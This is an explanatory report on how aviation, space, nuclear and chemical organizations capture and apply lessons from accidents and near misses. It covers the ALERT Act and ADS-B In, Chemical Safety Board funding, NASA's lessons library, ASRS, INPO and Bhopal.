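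That spring the House passed its own bill, the ALERT Act, by 396 to 10. It would require ADS-B In wherever ADS-B Out is already required, and also covers helicopter routes and controller training. According to CBS News' *House passes aviation safety bill in response to deadly midair collision*, military aircraft would need collision-prevention equipment by 2031, with exceptions for fighters, bombers, drones and other special-mission aircraft. The NTSB had said an early draft fell short, but accepted that the amended version would address its recommendations once agencies carried it out. Victims' families disagreed, arguing that some of the technology in the bill was not ready to install, so companies would ask for waivers and Congress would face pressure to delay.

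Cruz and Cantwell announced a compromise on November 17, 2026, at an event the families had organized outside the Capitol. House and Senate negotiators had agreed to require ADS-B In on airliners and other civilian aircraft. The rules for military aircraft were still under negotiation, Walsh (2026) reported the next day in *Lawmakers Reach Deal on ADS-B In Mandate*. Cruz said he thought Congress could pass the bill by the end of the year. The Senate's version gave airlines until the end of 2031 to fit the equipment, almost 24 years after the NTSB's 2008 letter.

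### The attempts to close the Chemical Safety Board

A board needs continued funding to keep repeating a request for 24 years. President Trump has repeatedly proposed ending all funding for the U.S. Chemical Safety Board (CSB), beginning in his first term, and Congress has refused each time.

The administration's main argument for closing the Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB) is that other agencies can already do its work. In its budget, quoted in KIRO 7's *Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board at risk of losing funding* (2026), the White House says the CSB "duplicates more than adequate capabilities" at the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). The White House has also named the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace safety regulator, as an agency with overlapping capabilities, and it presents the closure as a way to shrink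 the government.

The agencies do overlap at the scene of an accident. On May 26, 2026, a tank ruptured at a pulp and paper mill in Longview, Washington, and killed 11 people. The EPA, OSHA, the state labor department and the CSB all took part in the investigation. A company may have to answer similar questions several times as a result.

Jordan Barab, a former OSHA official, replies that the regulators mainly want to know whether a company broke existing rules. In WTOP News' *Trump administration wants to close the watchdog investigating West Virginia’s chemical disasters* (2026), he says the CSB can also examine causes that no rule covers, such as tired workers, poor maintenance or a change of management. After a toxic release killed a worker at a DuPont plant in West Virginia in 2010, the CSB traced the leak to deferred maintenance, poor planning and poor communication between operators.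 Speaking to KIRO 7 about Longview, Marty Cohen, who heads a university department of environmental and occupational health, likewise said that preventing another accident may require knowing more than which regulations a company had violated.

Barab, a former regulator, also credits the CSB's recommendations with many of the industry's safety improvements. The board has issued more than 1,000, and companies, trade associations and state regulators have adopted many of them. This is evidence that industry finds the board's work useful, but we can't tell from Barab's opinion how many accidents the changes prevented.

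The EPA and OSHA could hire people to look for deeper causes, so the difference in methods does not fully answer the White House. Independence is harder to replace, since FAA investigators would have had to blame their own employer for the placement of Route 4. The CSB is also free to criticize regulators. In 2026 it called the administration's plan to loosen the EPA's rules on preventing chemical accidents "a significant step backwards", which EPA staff could hardly have said in an official report. The attempts to close the board began years before this criticism, so it cannot have caused them.

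A 2026 House spending bill would have cut the CSB's budget for fiscal 2027 by 43%, from $14.4 million to about $8.2 million, according to Chemical Processing's *Congress Considers Drastic Budget Cuts to Chemical Safety Board*. The sponsor, Representative Mike Simpson, defended the broader bill as fiscally responsible. Catherine Sandoval, a board member until July 2025, said the CSB could not keep its staff on the reduced budget. The House Appropriations Committee took up the bill soon after the Longview disaster and approved $14 million instead, KIRO 7 reported.

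Both chambers and the president must still approve that money. Congress had passed no regular spending bill for fiscal 2027 when the year began on October 1 (The Vanguard USA, *Senate MilCon Bill Funds Full $28.6B Construction Request*, 2026). A stopgap law funds federal agencies until December 11, 2026 (National Law Review, *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA’s TSCA Fee Authority*, 2026). The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released its own bill for the Interior Department, the EPA and related agencies on November 12, leaving Congress about a month to settle the CSB's budget or pass another stopgap.

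## Do lesson libraries get used?

A lesson library can pass a board's findings on to engineers only if they use it. Some of the best evidence on whether they do comes from NASA, where auditors twice asked project managers how often they used the agency's library and whether it had helped.

The Lessons Learned Information System (LLIS) is a library that began on paper in 1992 and moved online in 1994. By 2002 it held more than 900 lessons from both successes and failures.

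### How a lesson gets into the library

The NASA Office of Inspector General's *Review of NASA's Lessons Learned Information System* (2012) describes the route that NASA laid down in 2005:

1. An employee or project team submits a draft to a committee at one of NASA's centers, or the committee identifies a lesson itself.
2. The committee checks the draft, with an expert's help if necessary, and adds a recommendation.
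3. The center clears the text with its export-control, patent, legal and public-affairs staff.
4. A manager at headquarters reviews it, and a curator adds it to the searchable database.
5. The center writes the recommendation into its own standards and training.

A lesson included in an engineering standard can help people who never open the library. But the auditors found that four of the ten centers had no committee, and six did not cross-reference lessons to their engineering standards.

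A library also needs a rule that requires people to check it. In the early 2000s NASA directed managers to consult LLIS before major milestones and to submit their own lessons throughout a project.

### What managers told the auditors

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the library after NASA lost two spacecraft at Mars in 1999. GAO's *NASA* (2002) describes a lesson that NASA had recorded but not applied. After losing Mars Observer, launched in 1992, NASA concluded that spacecraft should transmit data during critical moments. Mars Polar Lander could not transmit during its descent, so when it failed, investigators could name only the most probable cause, which was that its engines had shut down too early. A better database would have helped if the designers hadn't known about Mars Observer, but not if they knew and left the equipment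 out to save money.

GAO's *Survey of NASA's Lessons Learned Process* (2001) provides most of the figures behind that review. The Inspector General's staff questioned a smaller group ten years later.

| | GAO, 2001 | NASA Office of Inspector General, 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Whom they asked | All 192 program and project managers | Managers of the 32 flight projects launched from January 2005 to May 2011 |
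| Replies | 115 | 28 |
| Had searched LLIS | 45%, in the previous two years | 16 of 28, during their project |
| Had contributed a lesson | 23%, in the previous two years | 12 of 28 |
| Had benefited | 17.5% had applied a lesson from it | 6 of 28 called it useful |

The surveys used different questions and different groups, so we can't tell from them whether use rose or fell. Another 29% of the managers in the first survey did not know how often they had searched, so the true share may be higher than 45%. But managers who ignored the library may also have been more likely to ignore the questionnaire. Even with these doubts, the figures are poor for a system that NASA had told its managers to use. In 2001, 27% of them had not heard of it before the survey arrived.

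Some managers searched only to comply with the rule. One told the Inspector General's staff that his team had found nothing useful, "but we were able to say that we had checked this box".

Contributions were also low. From 2006 through 2009 the agency added 84 lessons, and 47 of them came from one center, the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) in California. Funding doesn't explain the difference. Over three years JPL received $70,000 for this work and contributed 35 lessons, while the Glenn Research Center in Ohio received about $470,000 and contributed five. Part of Glenn's money, however, paid for knowledge sharing across the agency. The auditors found that both centers had fully followed the official procedure. JPL also had an internal lessons process that covered all its projects, so its engineers may have been more used to writing lessons down.

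People may still be learning even when they seldom use a lesson library. When GAO asked managers where they found lessons, they named engineering reviews first, then project briefings and informal talks with colleagues. One manager told the Inspector General's staff that his team had applied its lessons directly to the next satellite in the series, which may well have been the best place for them, and saw no use for them elsewhere. But NASA had built LLIS to share lessons between centers, and a conversation at one center doesn't help engineers at another.

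### What NASA changed

After GAO's review, NASA improved the search function and accepted lessons in more formats. But from 2007 its rules no longer explicitly required managers to consult LLIS, and managers could wait until the end of a project to record lessons. By then the original manager might have left and the early design decisions might have been forgotten. In 2009 the chief engineer wrote to the centers urging teams to record lessons while their memories were fresh, but he later acknowledged that the letter had made no measurable difference. LLIS already contained an entry on the failure to record lessons, NASA's *Lessons Learned Not Being Inputted Into Lessons Learned Information System (LLIS) Database* (2002).

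The Inspector General questioned whether LLIS was worth about $750,000 a year. The chief engineer replied that it was, citing monthly usage figures. Both could have read their evidence correctly. NASA has reported thousands of visitors a month, but the site is public and its visitors include people in education and manufacturing, so it could be popular and still be of little help to NASA's project managers.

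NASA kept the library and appointed a chief knowledge officer to oversee this kind of work. NASA's *Knowledge Policy for Programs and Projects* (2019) revised the agency's rules again. The agency also started a twice-yearly review of the knowledge most critical to safety and mission success. NASA says the chief knowledge officer draws on LLIS entries, accident findings and technical reports for this review, so somebody now has to read the library regularly. According to NASA's *Lessons Learned*, LLIS remains the agency's main way of collecting and sharing lessons, alongside courses, briefings and a series of articles. These changes are sensible, but only another survey of project managers would show whether they use the library more than they did in 2011.

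### Libraries for airliners and chemical plants

The FAA runs a public online library of lessons from major airliner accidents, including TWA 800. The agency selects the accidents and prepares the entries itself, so nobody outside it has to submit anything. Each entry is much fuller than a typical database record. It covers the investigators' findings, what designers and regulators had assumed before the crash, earlier warning signs, and the rules that changed afterward. An engineer can compare those assumptions with the ones behind a new design. Such entries take a lot of work, so the library can cover only a small selection of accidents.

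As Wood and colleagues explain, the Seveso Directive of 1982, a European law on major chemical hazards, required companies to investigate accidents and report them to the authorities. The authorities store the findings in eMARS, Europe's main database of industrial accidents, and the European Commission uses them to spread the lessons. France's environment ministry has run its own database, ARIA, since the early 1990s. Operators of regulated sites must report accidents to government inspectors, who are among ARIA's main sources. Both databases are free to read, and their natural users are safety engineers and inspectors.

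CCPS, an American center for chemical process safety, publishes the one-page *Process Safety Beacon* every month for operators and maintenance workers, who would be unlikely to search a database. Subscriptions are free, and CCPS usually offers it in about 30 languages. Each issue describes an accident and suggests what readers can do about it. In the 2014 issue on repeated accidents, CCPS told readers not to dismiss a report because the material or technology was different from their own.

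The use of these public sources is harder to measure than the use of LLIS. NASA's auditors could ask everyone who was supposed to consult LLIS, but the European Commission has no list of the engineers who should consult eMARS. Visits, subscriptions and views of the CSB's videos measure only reach. Wood and colleagues argue instead from their list of repeated accidents, which leaves out any company that looked up a past accident and avoided repeating it.

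### Why searching fails

Engineers won't search a library unless they suspect that there is something to find, and the first section showed how often they don't. When NASA's managers did search, they got too many results. One told GAO that it was hard to get past the irrelevant lessons to the few "jewels", and an official said that going through the database had taken about two weeks. Others told the Inspector General's staff that their projects were unique, or that the lessons came from projects "vastly different" from their own. They may often have been right. But the lesson that mattered for the shuttle's foam came from its O-rings, a vastly different part, and an engineer who filtered lessons by component would have discarded it.

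Entries also lose the context that would help a reader judge them. Wood and colleagues give the example of a report that lists a failed pump seal as the cause of a leak without recording whether anyone had inspected the pump or whether it suited the job, so the obvious response is to buy a better seal. They add that databases classify accidents differently, which makes their results hard to combine, and that many can be searched in only one language. In 2002 NASA kept every lesson in LLIS indefinitely and never checked whether it was still relevant, so a manager could not easily tell a current warning from one about equipment that no longer existed.

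The most useful entries are often the hardest to get. Managers told GAO that they were reluctant to share failures because colleagues might think less of them. One wrote that people "are never rewarded" for explaining how they caused a problem. Companies also face a legal risk, because a frank account of their mistakes could help the other side in a lawsuit. American law keeps the NTSB's reports out of suits for damages, but a company's own records usually have no such protection. Wood and colleagues list fear of legal consequences among the reasons that lessons don't leave the organization where the accident happened. Lawyers can make a report safer to publish by removing names, dates and decisions, but staff at another plant may need those details to recognize the same problem in their own work. Confidential systems such as aviation's Aviation Safety Reporting System partly address this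 problem by hiding who made the report.

### Sending the lesson to the user

GAO distinguished between libraries where users "pull" lessons by searching and systems that "push" lessons to them. It found that the Department of Energy automatically emailed its staff about important lessons. NASA has since done something similar with LLIS, using stored profiles of users' interests. The *Beacon* also pushes lessons, since it arrives whether or not the reader has a question.

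Ford, another of GAO's examples, gave its managers a reason to read what they received. Every plant had to raise productivity by 5% a year, and Ford's database contained tested ways to do it. Safety lessons rarely help managers meet an annual target, so Ford's success may not carry over to safety. GAO had also picked companies and agencies already known for sharing knowledge well, and did not compare them with others that had used the same methods and failed.

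An email can go unread as easily as a database, and it may arrive months before the reader faces the relevant decision. A lesson has a better chance at a design review or a job briefing, when people are already discussing what could go wrong. The background-software idea from Mellin and Bond is meant for this moment. If an engineer were designing a distillation column for ethylene oxide, the program would recognize both terms and underline them in red. Clicking on them would bring up information about earlier explosions in such columns. If only one term matched an accident, the line would be green.

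With such software, an ICI engineer working on the compressor house where hydrogen exploded in 1971 would have seen a green line for the 1969 ethylene explosion, and that might have been enough to start a conversation. But the software would miss the link between the shuttle's foam and its O-rings, because no keyword connects them. Looser matching would find more of these links but also produce many more false alarms, and engineers would soon learn to ignore the colored lines.

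A person can do the matching instead. One manager suggested to GAO that a project's systems engineer or mission assurance manager should read LLIS periodically and pass on whatever was relevant. Sharing one full-time reader across projects could also save time. If 30 projects each spent two weeks reading the database, that would take 60 weeks, more than one person works in a year. The NTSB's rapid reports work in a similar way. NASA's managers named reviews as their main source of lessons, so a reader who brought two or three old accidents to each review would be using a channel that people trust. This is a good argument for having such a reader, but it isn't evidence that doing so prevents accidents.

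### Can language models find the right lesson?

Language models could make searching less dependent on exact words. *Semantic Search with Sentence-BERT for Design Information Retrieval*, a 2022 NASA research presentation, tested this on LLIS. Sentence-BERT turns passages into lists of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings have similar numbers even if they share few words. The researchers trained it further for engineering documents and tested it on the use case of a project manager looking for relevant lessons. The presentation reports that the adapted model beat the original on standard measures of search quality.

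Newer systems also write answers from the documents they find. In retrieval-augmented generation, a program searches a collection and gives the passages it finds to a language model, which bases its reply on them. This makes the reply easier to check and should reduce invented facts. Petniunas, Iturra-Bocaz and Galuscakova built such a system on more than 10,000 NASA technical documents and lessons-learned reports (*RAG in the Aerospace Domain*, 2026). They compared OpenAI models with the open-source LLaMA, using automatic scores and user trials, and concluded that the approach worked for both technical and non-technical people.

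A missed lesson is harder to detect than an invented one, because a reader can check a cited accident against its source but is unlikely to notice a relevant accident that the program failed to return. To count these misses, experts would have to judge many old cases against each query. *Multi-Field Hybrid Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Maritime Accident Root Cause Analysis* (2026), which describes a system for finding past rulings on similar ship accidents, notes that these judgments are expensive and instead scores the searches automatically, using information attached to the rulings. This makes large tests practical, but two accidents can have similar information attached without sharing the lesson an investigator needs.

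A language model that misses relevant cases could also be riskier than a clumsy database. A manager who gets 200 irrelevant results knows the search went badly, but a fluent answer with three good examples looks complete even if it omits others. All these systems respond only when someone asks a question. A harder test would be to give one the plans for the compressor house that ICI enclosed in 1968, without mentioning ventilation, and check whether its response included the 1956 fire.

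## Why are near misses so easily lost, and how are they captured?

An event can't get into a lesson library unless somebody notices it and writes it down. A crash leaves wreckage, and investigators arrive within hours, but a near miss may leave only the memories of two or three people, who may not think anything went wrong.

### Did the system fail or hold?

People can take a near miss as a sign that the system nearly failed or that it held. Catherine Tinsley and Robin Dillon, who study decisions about risk at Georgetown University, call the first kind "vulnerable" and the second "resilient". One example on PreventionWeb, a website about disaster risk, is a hurricane that weakens just before it reaches a city. Residents can conclude that the threat was serious or that they needn't have worried.

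A near miss can show that a plant's protection works or that the plant was lucky. If a relief valve opens at the pressure its designers chose, the protection works, though someone should still ask why the pressure rose. If an operator notices the rising pressure only because they happened to walk past the gauge, the plant was lucky. After the cold shuttle launch of January 1985, managers could take the result as evidence that the backup O-ring worked, or as a warning because the first O-ring had not held.

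The classification matters because it changes what a manager should believe about the future. Suppose that a plant is equally likely to be sound or unsound, and that these invented figures give the chance of each outcome in a year:

| | Disaster | Near miss | Quiet year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound plant | 5% | 10% | 85% |
| Unsound plant | 20% | 40% | 40% |

At the start, the chance of a disaster is 12.5%. If a manager learns only that the year passed without a disaster, they should lower their estimate for the next year slightly, to 11.9%. If they learn that there was also a near miss, they should conclude that the plant is 80% likely to be unsound and raise the estimate to 17%. A manager who records the near miss as a success therefore lowers the estimate slightly when they should raise it.

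People do seem to treat near misses as successes. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked students, NASA employees and NASA contractors to rate the manager of a space project whose decisions led to a success, a near miss or a failure, depending on the version. Participants rated the manager about as well after a near miss as after a success, and both ratings differed significantly from the rating after a failure. People who worked on space missions made the same judgment as the students, so inexperience does not explain it.

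In a second set of experiments, Dillon and Tinsley told some participants about earlier near misses, then asked every participant to choose between a safer and a riskier option. Those who knew about the near misses were more likely to take the risk. They felt safer but did not necessarily think failure had become less likely, so a reasonable update to their estimate, as in the 11.9% case, may not explain their choice. Dillon and Tinsley suggest that the feeling of risk comes from mental associations, while a statistical estimate comes from applying rules. If they are right, giving managers an accurate probability may not be enough to make them cautious.

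A near miss can make people more or less cautious, depending on how they interpret it. *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) used scenarios that included a hurricane and a storm approaching an oil rig. People who saw an earlier near miss as a disaster that did not occur underestimated the danger and took more risks. Those who saw it as a disaster that almost happened were more willing to take precautions. This suggests that a report should describe what nearly happened as well as what did, such as how close an aircraft came to a mountain and what would have happened if the cloud had not parted.

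These were mostly decisions on paper, and a manager responsible for a real crew may be more careful. But BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies* describes some evidence from a real organization, a study of anomalies on NASA's uncrewed missions from 1989 to 2010. Staff recognized more near misses when leaders emphasized safety over other goals such as efficiency, and when they stressed the project's importance. More reports could mean that important missions had more anomalies, or that engineers watched them more closely, but the researchers found similar effects in laboratory experiments.

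Investors also valued companies more highly after a near miss than when no attack had taken place, according to a study of ransomware attacks cited in *Close Calls in Cyberspace* (van Steen, Wolbers and Del-Real, 2026). In these attacks, criminals lock a company's data and demand payment. A failed attack shows that a defense worked, but the attackers may have got through several others first.

### Which near misses airlines learned from

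Airlines have strong reasons to take near misses seriously, because an accident can ruin an airline and crashes are too rare to provide many lessons. *Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near‐Misses* (Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley, 2016) examined whether American carriers became safer after near misses. It found that airlines improved after their own accidents and those of other airlines, but improved after near misses only where the danger was obvious.

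Claims Journal's *Airlines Aren't Learning Enough From Near Misses* (2016) reports that airlines paid more attention to obvious dangers that had already caused accidents, such as a fire on board or ice on the wings, than to events that had not yet caused one, such as an airplane rolling on the runway when it should have been stopped. This means that a kind of crash has to happen before airlines take its warnings seriously. Peter Madsen suggested looking at events that the industry once considered unacceptable but that now happen often, which is close to a search for normalized deviance.

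Madsen told The Daily Universe's *BYU study shows inspecting airline near misses could improve safety* (2016) that airlines paid more attention to near misses than any other industry in the world. The result could also have an innocent explanation, because an airline that looked carefully at a rolling airplane and found nothing worth changing would show no more improvement in safety than one that ignored the event. Madsen also co-wrote the study of rocket launches, and the statistical trap that Bennett and Snyder described may affect other research that tries to predict accidents from past events.

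### The United crew and TWA 514

Even when pilots recognize a near miss, their warning may not reach the people who need it. On December 1, 1974, TWA Flight 514, a Boeing 727, was descending through cloud toward Dulles airport outside Washington. A controller cleared the crew for the approach while they were still far from the airport. The pilots took this to mean they could descend immediately to 1,800 feet, which was safe only closer to the airport. The plane hit a mountain in Virginia, and all 92 people aboard died. The NTSB attributed the crew's mistake to unclear air traffic control procedures.

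In October a United Airlines crew had misunderstood a controller in the same way and narrowly missed the same mountain, according to NASA (2013). The pilots told United, which recorded the lesson. But NASA (2021) explains that there was no way to pass the information to other airlines, so the TWA pilots never got the warning before they hit the mountain and died.

The FAA set up a reporting program in May 1975, but pilots had to report their mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licenses. According to AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*, the FAA recognized that its enforcement role "would discourage the aviation community from trusting and using the new program". It therefore asked NASA to receive the reports. NASA employed experts in aviation and human error but had no power to punish pilots. The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), funded by the FAA and run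 by NASA, began in April 1976.

### How a confidential report travels

ASRS is a form of confidential reporting, in which people report errors and near misses to a neutral body that hides their identity. This differs from anonymous reporting because the staff know who wrote the report for a while and can ask questions. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* describes what happens to a report:

1. A pilot, controller, mechanic, flight attendant or other aviation worker files it online or by post. The reporter's name and address go on a detachable strip at the top of the form.
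2. Two analysts, usually people with long experience as pilots, controllers or mechanics, screen it within five working days.
3. If it describes a current hazard, they send an alert without names to whoever can fix the problem, such as an airport or an FAA office.
4. They combine reports about the same event and select some for fuller analysis. An analyst may telephone the reporter to clear up details.
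5. Staff remove everything that could identify the reporter and send back the strip, stamped with the date, as proof that the person filed a report.
6. They put the coded account in a public database and destroy the original.

The FAA is not allowed to ask NASA who was involved, and NASA is not allowed to tell it. If the FAA learns about a violation from another source, such as radar, it can still record a finding against the pilot, but it will not impose a fine or suspend the pilot's license if the pilot reported the event to NASA and meets the other conditions. The pilot must have sent the report within ten days of the violation, or of learning about it, and must have had no violation on record in the previous five years.

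The waiver does not cover deliberate violations, crimes, accidents, or conduct that shows a pilot is unqualified or incompetent, but it gives a pilot who lands on the wrong runway by mistake a reason to report it. The FAA gives up some penalties in return for information that it might otherwise never receive, since a pilot who expected a fine would have good reason to keep quiet. The waiver may let some careless pilots avoid penalties, but the five-year condition limits how often anyone can benefit.

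The alerts are the part of ASRS most like the warning that TWA's pilots needed. In 2023 a report led officials to discover that a pilots' chart and a controllers' chart showed different directions for the same holding pattern, the loop that aircraft fly while waiting. An FAA office promised to correct the charts. After another report, Los Angeles airport agreed to enlarge and move a painted "X" that marked a closed area, because pilots could miss it in bad weather. These are small fixes, but the TWA crash also followed a misunderstanding about what a chart and a few words from a controller meant.

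ASRS cannot order anyone to make such repairs. Today, a report like the United crew's would probably reach the FAA within days, and the FAA would then have to decide whether to act on it. Nobody can measure how many crashes the alerts have prevented, because no comparable US fleet has flown without the system over the same fifty years. Other countries have copied the idea, including Britain in 1982 and Canada in 1985, and people have since proposed versions for computer security and AI.

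### Nuclear plants have to answer

The nuclear industry had a warning similar to the United crew's. In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and cooling water escaped. Operators cut back the emergency water, but the reactor was at only 9% of full power, and they stopped the leak after about 20 minutes. An engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, which had designed the reactor, wanted the company to give its customers clearer instructions. It had not done so by March 28, 1979, when the same kind of valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, whose reactor the company had also designed. Cooling water escaped, operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency water, and part of the reactor core melted.

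That December, American utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to set standards and share operating experience, the industry's term for what plants learn from their own problems and each other's. Plants report events to INPO, whose staff look for those that could happen elsewhere. For the most important ones, INPO issues recommendations that every plant is expected to carry out. Inspection teams, which include staff from other plants, visit roughly every two years and check whether managers have followed the recommendations.

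The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) is a private body and can't shut down a reactor, so it relies mainly on pressure from other utilities. It grades each plant and chief executives learn how theirs compare, so a poor grade embarrasses them in front of their peers. The grade can also affect what a company pays for insurance. Companies care about each other's grades because the public and the regulator may turn against all reactors after an accident at one. The political scientist Joseph Rees called his 1994 book about INPO *Hostages of Each Other*. The federal regulator also legally requires plants to report certain events and to have a procedure for passing operating experience to their staff.

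INPO's main advantage over ASRS is that somebody comes back to check. An airport can ignore an ASRS alert, and nobody had to answer the Washington controllers who proposed moving a helicopter route after the near miss of 2013. But peer pressure depends on a small industry with a shared reputation. A few dozen utility executives can know each other's grades, whereas a private pilot in Kansas has little reason to feel responsible for a charter company in Alaska. INPO also keeps its evaluations confidential, which makes managers more willing to be frank but prevents outsiders from judging how well the pressure works.

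Organizations can also comply with a mandatory response on paper without fixing the problem. In 2002 workers at Davis-Besse, the plant where the 1977 near miss happened, found that leaking boric acid had eaten a deep cavity into the steel lid of the reactor vessel. In one place only a thin stainless-steel lining held back the pressure. The regulator had warned plants about this kind of corrosion in 1988, and Davis-Besse had a program for dealing with it.

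### What the number of reports can and cannot show

ASRS received about 400 reports a month in its first years. In 2023 it received 106,087, or 408 every working day, and by the end of that year the total since 1976 had passed two million. Because the reports are voluntary, they can't show the true rate of anything, and trends in them can mislead. Suppose that 1,000 pilots fly at the wrong altitude one year and 10% of them report it. The next year 800 pilots fly at the wrong altitude, but 15% report it. Reports rise from 100 to 120 although the problem has become less common. An encyclopedia article, *Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)*, warns that people often mistake the reports for a statistically valid sample.

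A rise in reports can be misread as evidence of a healthy safety culture. AVweb's *NASA Says ASRS Record Numbers Reflect ‘Healthy Safety Culture’* describes 2023 as a "banner year", with reports expected to be 52% above the 2020 level. But the pandemic had grounded much of the fleet in 2020, and in 2019 ASRS received 107,879 reports, slightly more than in 2023. The increase since 2020 seems to reflect mostly the return of air traffic, though a healthy safety culture may also have contributed.

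The share of events that people report depends partly on whether they trust the system. Hospitals have studied this more than airlines have. *Just culture and its influence on nurse interns’ willingness to report*, a survey at five Egyptian university hospitals, found a strong correlation (r = 0.68) between willingness to report near misses and the belief that the hospital treated staff fairly. Trust and feedback mattered most, while the quality of the reporting process was not significantly related to willingness. Both measures came from the interns' own answers, so some of the correlation may arise because contented people rate both highly. *Resilience vs. vulnerability* (Jung, 2021), a study of radiation treatment, found that feeling safe to speak up mattered more for reporting the closer an event had come to causing harm. If so, an organization that punishes mistakes will lose reports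 of the most serious near misses first.

Staff may also not know what counts as a near miss. In a survey of 349 nurses, *Near-miss organizational learning in nursing within a tertiary hospital*, only 33% correctly recognized a near miss, and about half said they rarely or never reported one. Others know the definition but think it impractical to report every case. A nurse in *Fix and forget or fix and report* described picking up the wrong bag of fluid, noticing the mistake and putting the bag back. She had been told this was a near miss, but said "we would drown in paperwork" if nurses reported every such case.

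She had a point, because a system that receives every report can still miss the important ones. By a rough calculation from NASA's figures, ASRS issued about one alert for every 600 reports from 2014 to 2023, compared with about one for every 200 before that. The drop could be harmless, since several people may report the same hazard and many reports describe slips that no airport or chart office can fix. It could also mean that analysts with more to read are finding fewer of the hazards. Some years ago Linda Connell, then the director of ASRS, told InvestigateWest that the program's funding had been flat since 1997 while the number of reports was reaching record highs. About ten part-time experts reviewed every report, but they fully processed only 20%.

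NASA handles the volume of reports by sorting each one into at least a broad category first and analyzing later. When the FAA, the NTSB or Congress asks about a particular danger, analysts can usually search the collection and reply within two to ten working days. This works well once somebody suspects a problem, but an analyst still has to notice the first reports of a new problem among the 400 that arrive each day.

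Automatic flight data reveal events that pilots don't report. Many airlines download recordings of speed, altitude and control movements from their aircraft, and software marks every flight that exceeded a set limit, for example by approaching the runway too fast. Because the recorder runs whether or not the pilots noticed anything, an airline can calculate how often such events happen and whether they are becoming more common. The airline can collect the data without the pilots' trust but needs that trust to learn why they approached too fast, so many airlines encourage pilots to write an account of a flight that the software has marked.

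Such software detects only the events its designers specified, and only where the equipment works. The collision-warning data from Reagan National, for example, had a gap close to the runway. A confusing clearance may leave no trace if the pilots ask the controller to repeat it and then fly the right path. The recorder shows a normal approach, and only the pilots can report that they nearly flew into a hill because of the wording.

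## How can a lesson be built into rules and equipment?

A near-miss report helps only if somebody reads it and acts on it. Rules and equipment don't depend on readers, but somebody has to enforce the rules and keep the equipment running. The pesticide plant at Bhopal had equipment for containing a toxic leak, but on the night of the disaster most of it was out of use.

### The gas release at Bhopal

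The plant belonged to Union Carbide India, which was 50.9% owned by the American company Union Carbide. The plant made insecticides from methyl isocyanate (MIC), a liquid that boils at about 39°C and reacts violently with water. On the night of December 2, 1984, water got into a tank holding about 40 tonnes of MIC. The reaction heated the liquid until the pressure forced open a relief valve, and most of the MIC escaped as gas over a crowded part of the city.

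Four safeguards should have prevented the release or reduced the harm:

- A refrigeration unit was meant to keep the MIC near 0°C, which would have slowed the reaction. Managers had shut it down in June.
- A scrubber was meant to neutralize escaping gas with caustic soda, but it was on standby.
- A flare tower was meant to burn the gas. Workers had taken out a corroded section of its pipe and not replaced it.
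- Water jets were meant to absorb the gas, but they could not reach the top of the stack.

The scrubber and flare probably could not have coped with so much gas even in working order, because their designers had planned for much smaller releases. Cooling the tank, or storing less MIC, would have helped more.

Estimates of the deaths at Bhopal depend on who was counting and over what period. The state government of Madhya Pradesh confirmed 3,787, which Union Carbide cites as about 3,800. India's central government used 5,295 in 2010 when it asked the Supreme Court for more compensation. Amnesty International estimated in 2004 that more than 7,000 people had died within days and another 15,000 in the following twenty years. Survivors' groups have put the total at about 25,000. Official counts leave out victims whose deaths nobody registered or whose families could not prove the cause. The higher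 figures rely on estimates of later deaths, some of which might have happened anyway.

How the water got in is still disputed. Union Carbide's consultants argued in 1988 that a disgruntled employee had connected a hose to the tank. Workers and Indian investigators said that water used to wash nearby pipes had passed through leaking valves because nobody had inserted a slip-plate, the precaution that ICI had adopted in 1928 and later forgotten. The consultants replied that this water did not have enough pressure to reach the tank. Each side had a legal interest in its explanation, and the company never publicly named a saboteur. In 2010 an Indian court convicted seven former managers of causing death by negligence. Even if the sabotage account is right, the plant was storing a large amount of MIC without working refrigeration.

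### What Bhopal changed

The clearest results of Bhopal came within two years. In 1985 the American Institute of Chemical Engineers responded by founding the Center for Chemical Process Safety (CCPS). In 1986 Congress passed the Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act, which requires companies to tell local emergency planners about the hazardous chemicals they hold and to publish their yearly releases of many toxic ones. Bhopal was the main reason for the law, but there were others. In August 1985 a leak from a Union Carbide plant in Institute, West Virginia, had sent more than 100 people to hospital, and unions and environmental groups had already won right-to-know laws in several states and cities.

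The American rules of the 1990s had more mixed origins. An explosion at a Phillips plastics plant in Pasadena, Texas, killed 23 workers in October 1989. OSHA, the workplace safety regulator, proposed its Process Safety Management standard in July 1990. That November, Congress ordered OSHA to issue such a standard, in a law that also required the EPA to write rules protecting the surrounding public. OSHA finished its standard in 1992, and the EPA completed its Risk Management Program in 1996. Bhopal had shown how far a release could spread, but Congress might have done less without the deaths in Texas. Europe's Seveso Directive came before Bhopal, although European governments tightened it afterward.

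India's parliament passed the Environment (Protection) Act in 1986, which let the central government set standards and close dangerous plants. Its preamble cites a 1972 United Nations conference and doesn't mention Bhopal, but the timing leaves little doubt that Bhopal prompted it. A 1987 amendment to the Factories Act is easier to connect to the disaster because it added a chapter on hazardous processes and required companies to inform workers and neighbors about them. The Supreme Court's doctrine that hazardous companies are liable even without negligence came from a different gas leak, in Delhi in 1985, though the judges had Bhopal very much in mind. These changes did not end such accidents, and in 2020 styrene gas leaked from the LG Polymers plant in Visakhapatnam and killed at least 11 people living nearby.

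### Why a rule lasts, and how it loses its reason

A rule stays in force until somebody changes it. New engineers follow it because it is part of the job, and an inspector can enforce it without knowing its history. Equipment works similarly. Passengers benefit from the fuel-tank protection introduced after TWA 800 even if they have never heard of the crash.

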